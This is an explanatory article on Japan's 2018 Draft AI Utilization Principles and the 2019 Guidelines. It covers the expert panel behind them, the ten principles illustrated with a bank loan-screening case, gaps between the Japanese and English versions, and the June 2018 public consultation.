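# Japan's Draft AI Utilization Principles of 2018 and the Guidelines of 2019

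## The Conference and the studies behind the draft

The Draft AI Utilization Principles are ten non-binding principles for people and organisations that use artificial intelligence. The Conference toward AI Network Society (ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議), an expert panel of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, published them on 17 July 2018. It then developed them into the AI Utilization Guidelines, dated 9 August 2019. Both texts define a "user" as anyone who uses an AI system or service, including a company that offers AI to others and a person with a smart speaker at home. The Conference had already drafted guidelines for developers in 2017 and meant the 2018 draft to accompany them. The Japanese texts are authoritative, and the ministry marks its English versions as tentative translations.

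The 2018 draft takes up part of one chapter of the Conference's *報告書２０１８* (2018), or *Report 2018*. The earlier chapters set out the Conference's view of AI and the studies from which it drew its list of problems.

### The panel and its subject

The ministry's research institute, the Institute for Information and Communications Policy, convened the Conference in October 2016. It first met on 31 October, according to the ministry's history of the meetings (*開催経緯*). The Conference grew out of an earlier panel on the same subject, which had published an interim report in April 2016 and a final report that June.

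By July 2018 the Conference had 41 members, according to its membership list. Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo chaired it, with Hitoshi Mitomo of Waseda University as vice-chair. Its members included professors of law, engineering and economics, and senior executives of NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and the Japanese arms of IBM, Microsoft and Google. Suppliers had a lot of seats for a panel about to write principles for users. Katsunori Tanizaki, group chief information officer at Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, came from a business that buys more AI than it sells. The few consumer representatives included Tamayo Kimura, who ran the consumer advice office of a national housewives' association, and Miki Osada, secretary-general of a national federation of women's groups.

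The Conference did not study AI systems one at a time. Its subject was AI networking, the connection of AI systems, through the internet or other networks, with each other or with other kinds of system. Once a system is on a network its effects grow, the panel reasoned, and they can spread over any distance at once. The earlier panel had sketched four stages of this development:

1. A single AI system sits on a network but works alone. The Conference thought in 2018 that this stage was already arriving.
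2. Several AI systems on a network coordinate with one another.
3. Networks that include sensors and actuators (the parts that move things in the physical world) link up with the human brain or body and extend what people can do.
4. People and AI networks coexist in every area of life.

The order is loose. The third stage need not wait for the second, and the fourth can arrive without the third.

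The panel's goal for the fourth stage was a "Wisdom Network Society" (智連社会). "Wisdom" here means the human ability to apply intelligence to data and knowledge in order to imagine how people and society ought to be and solve the problems on the way there. People who master AI networks can pool this ability. The ideal is vague, but it contains an important distinction. Coexistence with AI networks is an objective state of affairs that might come about whatever anyone intends, whereas people must act to bring about a society in which they stay at the centre and direct the technology.

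### The 2017 developer guidelines

Japan first proposed principles for AI developers. At the G7 information and communications ministers' meeting in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016, its minister, Sanae Takaichi, handed out eight tentative principles for AI research and development, taken from the earlier panel's interim report. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a ministry slide deck, summarised Japan's proposal, which the other countries accepted, that the G7 lead international discussions towards "AI R&D Guidelines" as a non-regulatory and non-binding framework.

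The Conference drafted the guidelines. It sought public comments twice, and on 28 July 2017 it published a text with nine principles, which the ministry announced in its *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The principle of collaboration, meant mainly to increase the benefits of AI, is that developers should pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work with one another. Six more principles address risks: transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy and ethics. The last two, user assistance and accountability, are meant to make AI more acceptable to the people who live with it.

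The draft's full title includes the words "for International Discussions", and the ministry used it in such discussions. In September 2017 the G7 ministers mentioned it in an annex to their Turin declaration. A month later Sudoh and another member, Susumu Hirano, presented it at a conference on AI policy held jointly by the ministry and the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy economies.

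### Why the Conference turned to users

The Conference's definition of AI explains why there was a second text. It defined "AI software" as software that can change its own outputs or program during use by learning from data, information or knowledge, and gave machine-learning software as an example. An "AI system" is any system that contains AI software, such as a robot or a cloud service, and "AI" covers both. The Conference mainly had in mind the specialised AI already in use, but its definition could also cover autonomous or general AI, provided that the software changes through learning in the same way.

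A careful developer is not enough if an AI system keeps learning after release. The developer can test the system beforehand, but its behaviour a year later will depend partly on what its users and data providers have fed it. The Conference had reached this conclusion in its 2017 report, where it called for an international understanding of what users should attend to. It added that networked systems carry their benefits and risks across borders. In 2018 it also argued that writing down what users should do helps to clarify the relationships among developers, users and data providers.

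The argument works best for systems that keep learning. The Conference made an exception for systems whose operators take special measures against such change, and a bank may well buy a loan-screening model that its maker froze after training. The bank's care still matters, since it decides which applicants to score and what to do with the scores. But the reason for asking it to take care is then its own conduct rather than the system's learning.

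The Conference also chose soft law, guidance that is not legally binding but is meant to shape conduct. It argued that AI development and use were in their infancy and that statutory regulation might discourage firms from either. It preferred to build consensus among those involved through shared best practice and non-binding guidelines.

Most AI services reach people as part of ordinary information and communications systems, so the panel decided to examine the risks of those systems as a whole, not only the risks peculiar to AI. This is why the text devotes so much space to familiar matters such as hacking and software updates.

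### The subcommittees and the hearings

Two subcommittees did most of the work. Until October 2017, one dealt with development principles and the other with impact. The Conference then reorganised them into a subcommittee on "environment" (環境整備), meaning framework conditions, and one on impact assessment. The Conference chartered the environment subcommittee to work out what people should consider when they use AI and to follow the international debate on the developer guidelines. According to the Conference secretariat's *事務局説明資料* (2018), the other subcommittee was responsible for impact assessment by sector, indicators of AI networking and the outlook for the "ecosystem", the web of dependence between developers, service providers and users.

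Hirano, a professor at Chuo University, chaired the environment subcommittee, and Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor of law and politics at the University of Tokyo, chaired impact assessment. Both had also led the previous subcommittees, as the Conference's minutes of July 2017 show, so the same two men led work on the developer guidelines and then on the text for users. Their deputies, George Shishido of the University of Tokyo and Takehiro Ohya of Keio University, were both law professors. Engineers and computer scientists served as technical advisers. Many members sat on both subcommittees, including practising lawyers, economists, company technologists and the consumer representatives.

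The two bodies met jointly because their subjects overlapped heavily. Between October 2017 and May 2018, the full Conference met three times and the subcommittees held five joint meetings. At the first joint meeting, on 6 November 2017, Koichi Takahashi of the research institute RIKEN proposed adding public administration to the fields under study because it greatly affects people's lives. Fumio Shimpo of Keio University supported the proposal, and public administration later became one of the panel's five case studies. According to the minutes, Tomoaki Watanabe, also of Keio, said at the same meeting that operators need to keep logs if anyone is to find the cause of an accident, prevent another and settle who is responsible.

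Between January and April 2018 the Conference also heard 17 organisations, mainly companies already working with AI, with some administrative bodies and industry associations. They came from five fields:

- self-driving vehicles
- medicine
- personnel evaluation and hiring
- finance
- the automation of manufacturing and back-office work

The Conference published neither the witnesses' names nor what they told it, saying that disclosure would reveal their business strategies and could harm their operations. Confidentiality may have made the witnesses franker, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell which of the panel's concerns came from practice and which the members imagined. Some industry views did become public through talks to the full Conference. According to its list of meetings, members or their deputies from NTT Data, NEC, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Fujitsu gave talks on 19 December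 2017, most of them on promoting AI or its use. At the same meeting, Kimura and Osada spoke about AI from the consumer's side.

### From scenarios to principles

The studies began with scenarios. The panel had divided the uses of AI into 12 fields under three headings: public, individual and industrial. It covered town planning, health and goods in 2017 and administration, mobility and housing in 2018, leaving six fields for later. For each field it imagined uses of AI from the user's point of view, first within one domain and then across several, such as a mobility service linked to medical care and shopping. It then set out the benefits and risks of each use. It counted risks that AI created or made worse, as well as risks that AI reduced if an accident could still cause large-scale harm.

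Several worries came up repeatedly. A hacked system might fail and cause an accident, and people might be unable to reconstruct its decisions. Personal data might leak or be shared without consent. The panel also feared that profiling, the use of data to infer things about a person, could unfairly disadvantage people looking for work or a spouse.

Next the panel considered uses of AI in four settings: the city, the countryside, the home and the company. It sorted the uses in each setting into those that already existed or were close and those expected in the medium term. From these it developed five case studies, on fully self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, personnel evaluation and hiring, insurance, and administration, and listed the benefits and problems of each. A separate analysis covered what networking adds. In one example, a company's system miscalculates how much to produce, leaving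 supply chain partners who rely on its forecast with too little material or too much stock.

The panel's scenarios were informed speculation. It stressed that they were not exhaustive and that some assumed laws or technology that did not yet exist. Such scenarios can reveal types of problems, but not how often they will occur or which deserve attention first.

The Conference then sorted the problems from the case studies and the networking analysis into nine types, and in footnote 140 of *Report 2018* it noted which types each of the ten principles mainly addresses. Turned round, so that it runs from problem to principle, the footnote gives this map:

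| Type of issue | The panel's examples | Principles that mainly respond |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing accidents | Proper utilization; safety |
| Legitimacy and fairness | Discrimination, bioethics | Data quality; dignity and autonomy; fairness |
| Privacy | Respect for privacy, profiling | Privacy |
| Division of roles | Human judgement, cooperation between those involved | Proper utilization |
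| Acceptance | Explaining AI to its users | Accountability |
| Black box | Finding the cause of an accident | Transparency |
| Security | Measures against hacking | Security |
| Collaboration | Negotiation between AI systems | Collaboration |
| Data | Accuracy of training data | Data quality |

Self-driving cars illustrate the whole method. The panel expected them to bring large benefits by helping older and disabled people get to hospitals and shops, and perhaps by saving rural bus routes that lack drivers. It then listed the risks. Cars might fail to negotiate a merge, a hacked car might spread the problem to others, and a car with outdated software might misread an obstacle. The last risk was that, after an accident, nobody could verify how the AI had reached its judgement, and so nobody could establish who was responsible or divide liability properly.

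The Conference tagged this last problem "safety" and "black box", its term for a system whose results are hard to explain, with deep learning as the standard case. Footnote 140 links "black box" to the principle of transparency, which asks AI service providers and business users to pay attention to whether anyone can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain its results. Under that principle, the Conference raised for later work the question of whether operators should record and store the inputs and outputs. It gave the example of self-driving cars, with records kept as far as investigators need them to find the cause of an accident and prevent a repeat. Watanabe had said much the same about logs eight months earlier. The task falls to the business that runs the car, such as a driverless taxi company, not the passenger.

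It is harder to say how much of the list of principles came from the studies. Six of the ten principles (collaboration, safety, security, privacy, transparency and accountability) have the same names as principles in the 2017 developer guidelines, so the panel clearly did not write the list from scratch. It probably used the case studies more to work out what each principle would mean for a user than to choose the principles.

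The map is also coarse, as bank lending shows. The finance example among the five case studies was insurance, not lending, although the panel had looked at loans in its 2017 assessment and used loan screening in *Report 2018* to illustrate its categories of user. Suppose a bank's AI turns down an applicant because of bias in the training data. On the map, this case falls under legitimacy and fairness, which is linked to three principles that do not include transparency. Yet an applicant who gets no explanation will rarely find out that there was discrimination to complain about. The Conference seems to have seen the connection, because in its questions on transparency it named lending, medicine and hiring as fields where users of AI might have to be able to explain its results.

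## What the July 2018 draft said

The 2017 developer guidelines had put all users in a single category. The Conference divided that category in the third chapter of *Report 2018*, because it had to decide what role a bank plays before it could write down what the bank should do with loan-screening AI.

### Who does what

The draft divides AI users by whether they provide either of two kinds of service. An "AI service" gives other people the functions of an AI system, and an "AI-accompanying service" updates a system or trains it further. Anyone who offers either to others as a business, online or offline, is an AI service provider. All other users are end users, who are business users if they use AI in the course of business and consumer users if they don't. Legal form makes no difference, so a self-employed person can be a business user, and a company can be a consumer user if it uses AI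 for something other than business.

Four more roles lie outside the category of user:

- indirect users, who receive a service that an end user provides with AI
- data providers, who supply data to train AI systems that others use
- third parties, whose rights or interests suffer or benefit as a side effect of other people's AI
- developers, who carry out research and development on AI systems

An indirect user is therefore not a user. The Conference conceded in a footnote that the name could mislead and might need to change. The distinction matters because the principles set out what users should do but include no expectations for indirect users.

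One firm can hold several of these roles, according to a note under the chart of roles in the Conference's slide summary, *報告書2018* (2018). Usually this is a developer that keeps updating or retraining its system after selling it. The developer is then also an AI service provider, and the principles for users apply to it.

The Conference toward AI Network Society gave five illustrations: a medical cloud service, loan screening, a driverless taxi, fault detection on a production line and a smart speaker. Its *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) describes the loan case in English, with three parties. A developer supplies a screening system to a bank and continues to update and train the system, so the developer is also an AI service provider. The bank is a business user, which is a type of end user. The loan applicant is an indirect user.

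Small changes to the facts would change the roles. If the developer delivered a finished system and had no further involvement with it, the company would be only a developer, and the principles would apply only to the bank. If the bank gave the developer its repayment records to train a system for other lenders, the bank would also be a data provider.

The applicant fits the definition of an indirect user less neatly, because an indirect user receives a service and an applicant whom the bank turns down receives no loan. The illustration names the applicant rather than the borrower, so the Conference presumably counted handling the application as part of the service. On a stricter reading, a refused applicant would be a third party.

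### The ten principles

In the English version, the ten principles come to this:

1. Proper utilization: users should "make efforts" to use AI within a proper scope and in a proper manner, with suitable roles for people and AI and among the users themselves.
2. Data quality: users and data providers should "pay attention" to the quality of the data from which AI systems learn.
3. Collaboration: AI service providers, business users and data providers should "pay attention" to how AI systems and services work together, and all users should "take it into consideration" that networking can create or amplify risks.
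4. Safety: users should "take into consideration" the need to keep AI from harming anyone's life, body or property by way of actuators and the like.
5. Security: users, and those who supply data, should "pay attention" to how secure AI systems and services are.
6. Privacy: users and data providers should "take into consideration" the need to protect other people's privacy and their own.
7. Human dignity and individual autonomy: users should "respect" both when they use AI.
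8. Fairness: AI service providers, business users and data providers should "take into consideration" the need to keep AI's judgements from discriminating unfairly against individuals.
9. Transparency: AI service providers and business users should "pay attention" to whether anyone can verify an AI's inputs and outputs and explain its judgements.
10. Accountability: AI service providers and business users should "make efforts" to be accountable to stakeholders, including consumer users and indirect users.

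None of these verbs commits anyone to a result. "Make efforts" (努める) calls for action, but a bank can make an effort and still fail. "Pay attention" (留意する) seems weaker, since someone can pay attention to the quality of data without changing the data. "Take into consideration" mostly translates 配慮する, which is closer to "take care". The Conference chose that verb for physical harm, invasion of privacy and discrimination. Oddly, under this wording, a bank should make efforts to be accountable to loan applicants but need only pay attention to whether it can explain what its AI decided.

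Consumers have lighter duties than businesses. They should consider safety, security, privacy and dignity, but transparency and accountability concern only those who use or provide AI as a business, and fairness concerns only those businesses and data providers. Even where the same sentence covers all users, the Conference expected its content to differ between them. For example, to use AI properly, a service provider needs information from the developer about offering the system to others, while an end user needs information from the provider about using it. The Conference added that responsibility should vary with a user's ability and knowledge, and with how easily the user can take the necessary measures.

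The Conference sorted the principles into three groups. The first three mainly promote benefits, the next three (safety, security and privacy) mainly mitigate risks, and the last four mainly foster trust, though by the Conference's own account all ten also reduce risks. Transparency, which the 2017 developer guidelines had listed among the risk principles, moved to the trust group. The Conference also put fairness in that group, which is a little strange because unfair discrimination harms a loan applicant even if the public never hears of it.

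### The points to discuss

Single sentences like these settle very little, so the Conference listed 30 points to discuss under the principles, one of them twice. Most end in のではないか, roughly "might it not be that …?", a form that suggests an answer without committing the speaker to it. Six also raise the questions of when the expectation should apply, and how far it should go or what it should contain. Four topics among the points matter most for decisions about individuals.

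The first is human intervention. Where it is necessary and possible, the Conference suggested, a person should decide whether and how to use an AI's judgement. Its example was medicine. It then asked what the test for human intervention should be, and offered four considerations:

- the rights and interests of the indirect users and others whom the judgement affects, and what those people want
- the reliability of the AI's judgement compared with a human's
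- the time available for a human to judge
- the ability that one can expect of the user

These considerations can conflict. A loan may decide whether a small business survives, and a bank usually has time to think, so both the stakes and the available time favour a human check. But if the system predicts defaults better than loan officers do, its reliability is a reason against a human check. The Conference did not assign weights to the considerations. It raised human intervention again under fairness, this time as a safeguard against discrimination. That is a separate reason for a human check, because a system can be accurate on average and still treat one group unfairly.

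The collaboration principle led to a list of six risks that arise or grow when AI systems are on a network. The Conference's annex on networking, in the version it put out for consultation, gives examples:

- One firm's trouble can spread. If a hospital's system loses its connection after a disaster, the shared allocation of ambulances and beds may break down.
- Coordination can fail, or succeed in a harmful way. Competitors that set prices with a common algorithm might form a "digital cartel".
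- Nobody may be able to verify a decision that several systems reached together, so a victim may be unable to prove which of them caused the loss.
- A few AI systems can become too influential.
- Personal data from many fields can collect in one place, where combining them identifies a person and reveals what that person has done.
- Systems can behave unexpectedly. A household robot and an air conditioner might make conflicting decisions about the temperature, and the owner might not know which one was in charge.

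Excessive influence is the most serious of these for borrowers. The Conference reasoned that data tend to concentrate, so one foundational AI system could support the applications of many different firms. Those applications would then share that system's assessment of a person. In the annex's example, one lender refuses an applicant, every other lender does the same, and the applicant's business struggles to continue. The developer of the foundational system could also deliberately steer the results to disadvantage a particular person or company.

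A principle for individual users does little to solve this problem, because each bank may have used its system carefully. The principle is only that users should bear the risk in mind. A footnote clarifies that it does not oblige anyone to connect their systems, and that each firm can decide whether to join or leave a network. A bank that leaves might give the applicant an independent assessment, but the principle gives it no particular incentive to do so. The Conference was mainly thinking of a later stage of AI networking, in which systems coordinate with one another, so it was describing a possible future rather than a pattern it had found among lenders.

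The Conference dealt with profiling under privacy. It named personnel evaluation, hiring and lending as fields in which profiling could seriously affect a person's rights and interests, and suggested that, in these fields, AI service providers and business users should carefully consider "the privacy, etc." of the person concerned. The Conference did not specify what other interests "etc." might cover. It also did not suggest that a bank should ask permission before profiling an applicant or let the applicant object. It was firmer about sharing personal data, saying that providers, business users and data providers should take appropriate measures so that an AI does not decide to pass such data to third parties without the person's consent.

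The Conference leaned towards expecting AI used in lending to be explainable, but noted that deep learning predicts accurately even though it is hard to explain. A bank might therefore have to choose between a more accurate model and one whose loan refusals it can explain, and the Conference did not say which the bank should choose.

According to a note to the draft's transparency principle, the Conference did not intend anyone to disclose algorithms, source code or training data, and readers should also allow for privacy and trade secrets when they interpret the principle. This limit is reasonable for most applicants, who would learn little from source code. It is more of an obstacle to an outside researcher who suspects that a lender's training data are biased, because the principle gives the researcher no way to look at the data.

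### A refused loan applicant

Suppose a shop owner applies for a loan, the bank's AI gives the application a low score, and the bank turns it down. If the Conference's suggestions are taken as answers, the bank should have used information from the developer to learn what the system is suited for and what its risks are, well before the application arrived. It should also check regularly that it is still using the system properly, keep the software up to date, and retrain the system with better data if its accuracy falls. It should consider whether the training data represent the population properly and whether they carry social bias.

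When the system scores the shop owner, the bank should treat the profile with care and consider having a person decide how to use the score. It should record the inputs and outputs and be able to explain the result. It should also have an AI policy in which it discloses that it uses AI and explains the proper scope and manner of use, the risks, and where people can go with questions.

The Conference did not decide whether a loan officer must look at every refusal, only doubtful ones, or none. It also did not say how much of the record the bank should keep. An "explanation" could mean the reasons for this refusal or a general description of how the bank scores applications. The bank may "notify or announce" its policy, so a page on its website might be enough. If only the developer understands the model, it is unclear whether the developer or the bank should answer the shop owner. As an AI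 service provider, the developer has the same duties of transparency and accountability as the bank. The Conference's only guidance on dividing the work between them is to consider what each party knows and can easily do.

The shop owner cannot demand any of this under the draft, because it is soft law. Even a bank that followed every suggestion would not have to show its algorithm or training data, have someone reconsider the application, or compensate the shop owner for a mistake. If the shop owner suspects that the bank entered the wrong income, the rules on protecting personal information are the place to look, because the Conference treated requests to check which data a system used, and whether they were correct, as a matter for those rules in a footnote. The contact point in the bank's policy is the closest thing to a remedy, but the Conference did not say what the staff there should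 do with a complaint.

### Where the English version differs

The Conference's English version is a set of slides and leaves out most of the report's reasoning. It also differs in meaning from the Japanese in several places.

The most visible change is in the name of the second principle, which is 適正学習 ("proper learning") in Japanese and "data quality" in English. The Japanese name matches that of the first principle, "proper utilization". The text of the second principle is about the quality of data in both languages, so the English name is arguably more accurate, but it leaves out the idea that users have a part in how an AI system learns.

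The passage on manipulation differs more in substance. In the Japanese version, the Conference asks whether it is appropriate to expect users to watch for the risk that AI will manipulate their decisions or emotions, or that they will depend on it too much, and who should play what role in dealing with such risks. The first question is a good one, because a person who is being manipulated is badly placed to notice it. In the English version, users "may be expected to pay attention" to these risks, so an English reader would not know that the Conference had left the question open.

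Another difference between the two versions affects the loan case. In the Japanese, a business's policy on AI should include the fact that it uses AI (ＡＩを利用している旨), while in the English it should include "the fact that they provide AI services". A bank that screens applications with a system it has bought does not provide an AI service as the Conference defines the term, so on a literal reading of the English, the bank could leave applicants unaware that AI was involved. The Japanese version, which is authoritative, clearly covers the bank.

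The English version also makes smaller changes. In the fairness points, it narrows 信条, "creed" or "belief", to religion. In the safety principle, users are meant to take care that AI does not cause harm, but the English has them "take into consideration that" it will not, as if this were a fact to keep in mind.

### What the Conference left for later

The Conference called the 2018 text a step towards a "final output" and listed the work that remained. The 2017 developer guidelines had opened with a statement of purpose and five basic ideas, but the draft for users had neither. The Conference thought the text would need both, and that writing them would require working out how the principles relate to one another. Some members thought points under one principle could serve as premises for points under another.

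The Conference also had to spell out duties by type of user. So far it had sorted people by their outward role in providing or using AI. Members suggested further distinguishing people who know they are using AI from those who do not, and consumers who manage a system or can adjust its inputs and outputs from other consumers. They also thought that children, older people and people with disabilities might need separate treatment. The Conference wanted more concrete advice, especially for consumers, and considered handbooks and workshops to communicate it. For every point, it would also have to ask what AI changes compared with ordinary information systems.

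The draft also left the form of the final text undecided. The Conference could issue a guideline for all fields, as it had for developers, or a "meta-guideline", a basic guide for people in each field to consult when writing their own guidelines. The argument for a meta-guideline was that problems differ between fields and laws differ between countries. Under that option, the financial sector would have to decide for itself when a loan officer should review a refusal and how much the bank should explain.

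## The public consultation of June 2018 and what it changed

The Conference invited comments on a full draft of *Report 2018* from 12 to 26 June 2018. This gave the public only fifteen days to respond to about 80 pages and their annexes, compared with more than three weeks for the 2017 report. The subcommittees then discussed the report again at their sixth joint meeting, as did the full Conference at its tenth, and the Conference published it on 17 July.

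The Conference's draft replies, written for discussion after the deadline, list 72 summaries of the main opinions with an answer to each. The final version is annex 5 of the report, and its wording may differ. The summaries do not each represent a separate submission. They do not name the commenters, and ten follow almost the same formula, that the Conference should delete a passage or else reclassify it as a risk common to ordinary technology, markets or the like. One commenter may well have supplied a good part of the list. Only 24 of the summaries concern the ten principles, because the consultation covered the whole report.

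Each of the first eight principles had at least one commenter who wanted it deleted. The Conference kept all ten principles and did not change their wording between the consultation draft and the July text. It edited the explanations, footnotes and points to discuss around them.

### Law or guidance

One commenter wanted the state to identify technically clear harms to society and pass laws with penalties against them. Another also preferred legislation, arguing that ad hoc soft law is hard to predict and so discourages companies from investing in AI. This commenter said that a government that wants to regulate should pass reasonable laws that fit the rules in other fields.

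The Conference responded to both objections with its usual argument that AI was too new for legislation. That is a reason not to legislate yet, but it does not answer the second objection, that soft law itself discourages investment. A bank that cannot tell whether courts or customers will treat "make efforts" as a standard faces the uncertainty the commenter described.

Other commenters wanted the Conference to limit the text's influence. One asked it to state that the report would not affect regulation of any kind, even non-binding government announcements. Another wanted a promise that later revisions would not apply to systems already developed. The Conference replied that the principles were for international discussion and did not regulate or restrain Japanese businesses, but that it hoped people would share the ideas widely. These positions are somewhat at odds, since guidance that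 restrains nobody has little effect. The Conference also promised that a panel including AI researchers and industry would deliberate carefully on revisions, but it did not say whether existing systems would be exempt.

### What users can manage

The most practical objection was that users cannot judge whether they are using AI properly or whether its training data are good enough. The commenter wanted separate duties for each type of user, and data quality standards that depended on the kind of data and the AI's purpose. The Conference replied that it expected users to do only what they reasonably could, and promised to add this to the text. It also pointed out that the two principles help prevent deliberate misuse and deliberate training on bad data.

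This answers the complaint that the principles require too much of a person with a smart speaker, but it does not supply the standards the commenter asked for. A bank can infer that the Conference expects more of it than of a household, but it cannot tell how many loan records it should check for errors before training a system on them.

A more radical comment was that people cannot evaluate a machine's judgements at all, so the Conference should stop describing people as in charge. If that were true, a loan officer who reviewed an AI's refusals would add little. The Conference merely restated its ideal of a society with people at the centre and noted that the G7 was also discussing "human-centred AI". It could have given a better answer from its own draft, which already listed the reliability of AI compared with people among the considerations for human intervention.

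A commenter from the business side objected to the collaboration principle. The commenter accepted that open connections between systems help innovation, but argued that a company should be free to keep its system closed to stand out from competitors, and that the ability to disconnect was what needed protection. The commenter also wanted to move the warning about networked risks to the safety principle.

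The Conference agreed that each party could decide whether to connect and whether to leave later, taking the costs into account, and promised a footnote saying so. But a company may be unable to leave even when it is allowed to. A bank that has built its lending around a scoring system shared by many lenders, for example, may have no other workable way to assess applicants the next day. The Conference's argument about safety was stronger, because the safety principle concerns harm through actuators and similar devices, and a loan refusal that spreads from one lender to the next involves no actuator.

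### Is opacity a risk?

One commenter argued that the law already lets companies keep trade secrets, so opaque AI should be acceptable too, and that new legislation or the Antimonopoly Act could deal with any dominant firm that needed to be more open. The Conference replied that the holder of a trade secret can at least understand it, whereas even the operator of a deep-learning system may struggle to find out why it produced a result.

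This is probably the best of the 72 replies. A bank that keeps its scoring formula secret can still look up why it turned down the shop owner and correct a mistake, but a bank with an opaque model may not be able to do this even if it wants to.

The Conference also argued, less convincingly, that it had listed opacity as an "issue" (課題) and not as a risk. That is true of the chapter the commenters were discussing. But the July text still names "black-boxing" as a risk of AI in its opening summary, and under the collaboration principle it gives unverifiable decisions as an example of how networking can create or amplify risks.

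The Conference also replied, mistakenly, that the transparency principles for developers and for users both apply only "within a reasonable scope", given the characteristics and use of the technology. The principle for users has no such limit, either in the consultation draft or in the July text. Under it, AI service providers and business users should pay attention to verifiability and explainability. Its footnote about algorithms, privacy and trade secrets sets a different kind of limit. The closest wording is in the points to discuss, where the Conference asked in which cases, and how far, it should expect records and explanations in light of the technology and its use.

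The replies therefore present an open question as settled. A bank relying on them might conclude that it need not explain why it refused a loan if its model made this unreasonably hard, although the Conference leaned towards expecting lenders to explain their decisions.

One commenter supported the footnote that rules out disclosure of algorithms, while another wanted to add a principle of disclosure. The Conference told the second that the text already included verifiability and that publishing inputs and outputs needed careful thought because of privacy and trade secrets.

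### Ranking and defining the principles

In several comments, respondents asked the Conference to place some principles above others. They proposed different priorities: proper utilization, safety, or transparency together with accountability. The Conference answered that every principle was important and that it had not ranked them.

That describes the draft but does not defend it. If the bank can fully explain a refusal only by revealing details about other borrowers, transparency conflicts with privacy, and telling the bank that both are important does not help it. The disagreement among the comments suggests that ranking the principles would have been hard, and the Conference could have said so. It was more open in the report itself, where it said it planned to work out how the principles relate to one another.

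The Conference also declined to define accountability. It replied that the word generally means 説明責任, roughly "responsibility to explain", and that it was using the word in that general sense. But the shop owner cannot tell from this whether an accountable bank must only explain the refusal or must also correct a mistake. The Conference adopted a definition in 2019.

The Conference answered most requests to delete a principle by saying that the principle was important and responded to problems the panel's studies had identified. Some commenters had given no reason for their request. A more substantial objection, to the security and privacy principles, was that existing security standards already cover these risks and a report on AI need not repeat them. The Conference gave the same answer here, but it agreed that existing security standards could be useful and promised a footnote about them.

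### A business federation's response

*「AIネットワーク社会推進会議 報告書 2018（案）」に対する意見* (2018), submitted by the Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business federation, summarises a session on national AI strategies at the federation's summit that April. It does not discuss the ten principles.

The federation worried most that Japanese executives did not understand the value of AI. It contrasted Japan's AI market, which it put at about 250 billion yen, with annual research and development spending of over 1 trillion yen at Alibaba and about 2.5 trillion at Amazon, much of it related to AI. The comparison is rough because a national market is not the same thing as a company's research budget. The federation added that American companies sometimes paid newly graduated AI engineers 50 to 60 million yen because their managers could see the results. It recommended that Japanese executives take an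 online AI course of little more than ten hours.

新経済連盟 also proposed that Japan follow Singapore in giving researchers at national institutes more credit for joint work with companies. It also wanted Japan to use techniques that need little data, and to build the skills of experienced craftsmen, such as spotting defective products, into AI.

One of the 72 summaries matches this submission closely, and the Conference replied only that it would bear the points in mind. All three subjects nevertheless appear in the last chapter of the July text. A footnote there lists the federation's three techniques for scarce data (generative adversarial networks, semi-supervised learning and transfer learning) in the same order, so the footnote very probably comes from the submission. The federation wanted companies to use more AI and seems not to have regarded the principles as an obstacle worth mentioning.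 Other businesses may have felt differently, as the comment on closed systems suggests.

### How the drafts changed

The Conference revised its vision of the future before the public consultation. In an earlier draft, written before it had set the consultation dates, it predicted that human "wisdom" would grow as AI networking advanced. In the consultation draft, it warned that people might come to depend too much on AI networks and concluded that they would need more wisdom. It also gave the analysis of networking its own section and annex. The ten principles kept their names and their three groups throughout.

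The main changes to the principles' surroundings between June and July were these:

| Subject | Consultation draft, June | Published text, July |
|---|---|---|
| Users' differing abilities | A point to discuss, and a footnote on later work | Also a paragraph directly after the ten principles |
| Connecting systems | No statement that it is optional | A footnote leaves joining and leaving to each party |
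| Interoperability | Network service providers should pay attention to it | They should do so in light of the AI's characteristics and use |
| Decisions by networked AI | Networking may turn the whole system into a "black box" | Interactions between systems may become complex and hard to analyse |
| Standard data formats | No qualification | A footnote adds that not everything needs a standard |
| Security and privacy | No mention of international guidelines | Footnotes suggest that users, too, might follow guidelines such as the OECD's |
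| Data portability | Easy portability is desirable | Portability may be desirable in some cases |

The paragraph on ability is a smaller concession than it appears, because the Conference had already made the same suggestion in June and now repeated it where readers would see it sooner.

In a working draft from after the consultation, the Conference wrote in the footnote on connecting systems that the principle does not oblige anyone to collaborate. In July it changed this to say that the principle does not make collaboration essential for AI service providers and business users, presumably because a non-binding text could not oblige them anyway.

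The new wording on networks follows a commenter's suggestion almost exactly, and it is an improvement. The panel otherwise used "black box" mainly for single systems, but a network can pose a different problem. A credit bureau's system, a fraud detector and the bank's own model might each be explicable, but nobody might be able to work out how they produced a refusal together.

The Conference's replies do not reliably show what it changed. It promised the commenter who doubted that all data formats needed standards only that it would consider the point in future, but it added the footnote anyway. It gave the same answer to someone who feared that developers would ignore the 2017 developer guidelines and proposed audits like those in computer security, with lighter checks for unimportant systems. In the July text, the Conference hoped for work on making such guidelines effective once countries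 had agreed on them. A footnote mentions audits, and possibly different assessments for AI that could seriously endanger life, body or property or that performs an important social function. This was the closest the consultation came to producing a means of enforcement, and it concerned developers rather than users such as banks.

Some edits came even later and match none of the 72 summaries. The Conference called soft law the appropriate approach in the working draft but the appropriate basis for its approach in July, which leaves slightly more room for statute. It also changed "affordable" to "appropriate" in describing the terms on which it hoped everyone could use AI.

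Another late change weakened the wording on data portability. Portability lets people download their data from the organisation that collected it and let another organisation use it. It could help the shop owner take a repayment record from one bank to another lender. In the July text, the Conference wanted any decision on portability to take account of its cost, the state of competition and how far the public depends on the service.

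## How the draft became the 2019 Guidelines

In October 2018 the Conference set up an AI Governance Study Group (AIガバナンス検討会) to turn its ten principles into guidelines. Its chair was Hirano, who had also chaired the subcommittees behind the two earlier texts. According to the Conference's *報告書 2019（案）*, an early draft of its next report, the group invited specialists to speak on the principles and followed the debates at the OECD, the G7 and the European Union. By May 2019 the group had held eight meetings and the full Conference two.

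The Conference took comments on the draft report from 15 June to 2 July 2019 and received 15 submissions, seven from organisations and eight from individuals. It answered 67 numbered comments in *報告書2019（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*. The study group and the Conference each met once more before the Guidelines came out on 9 August.

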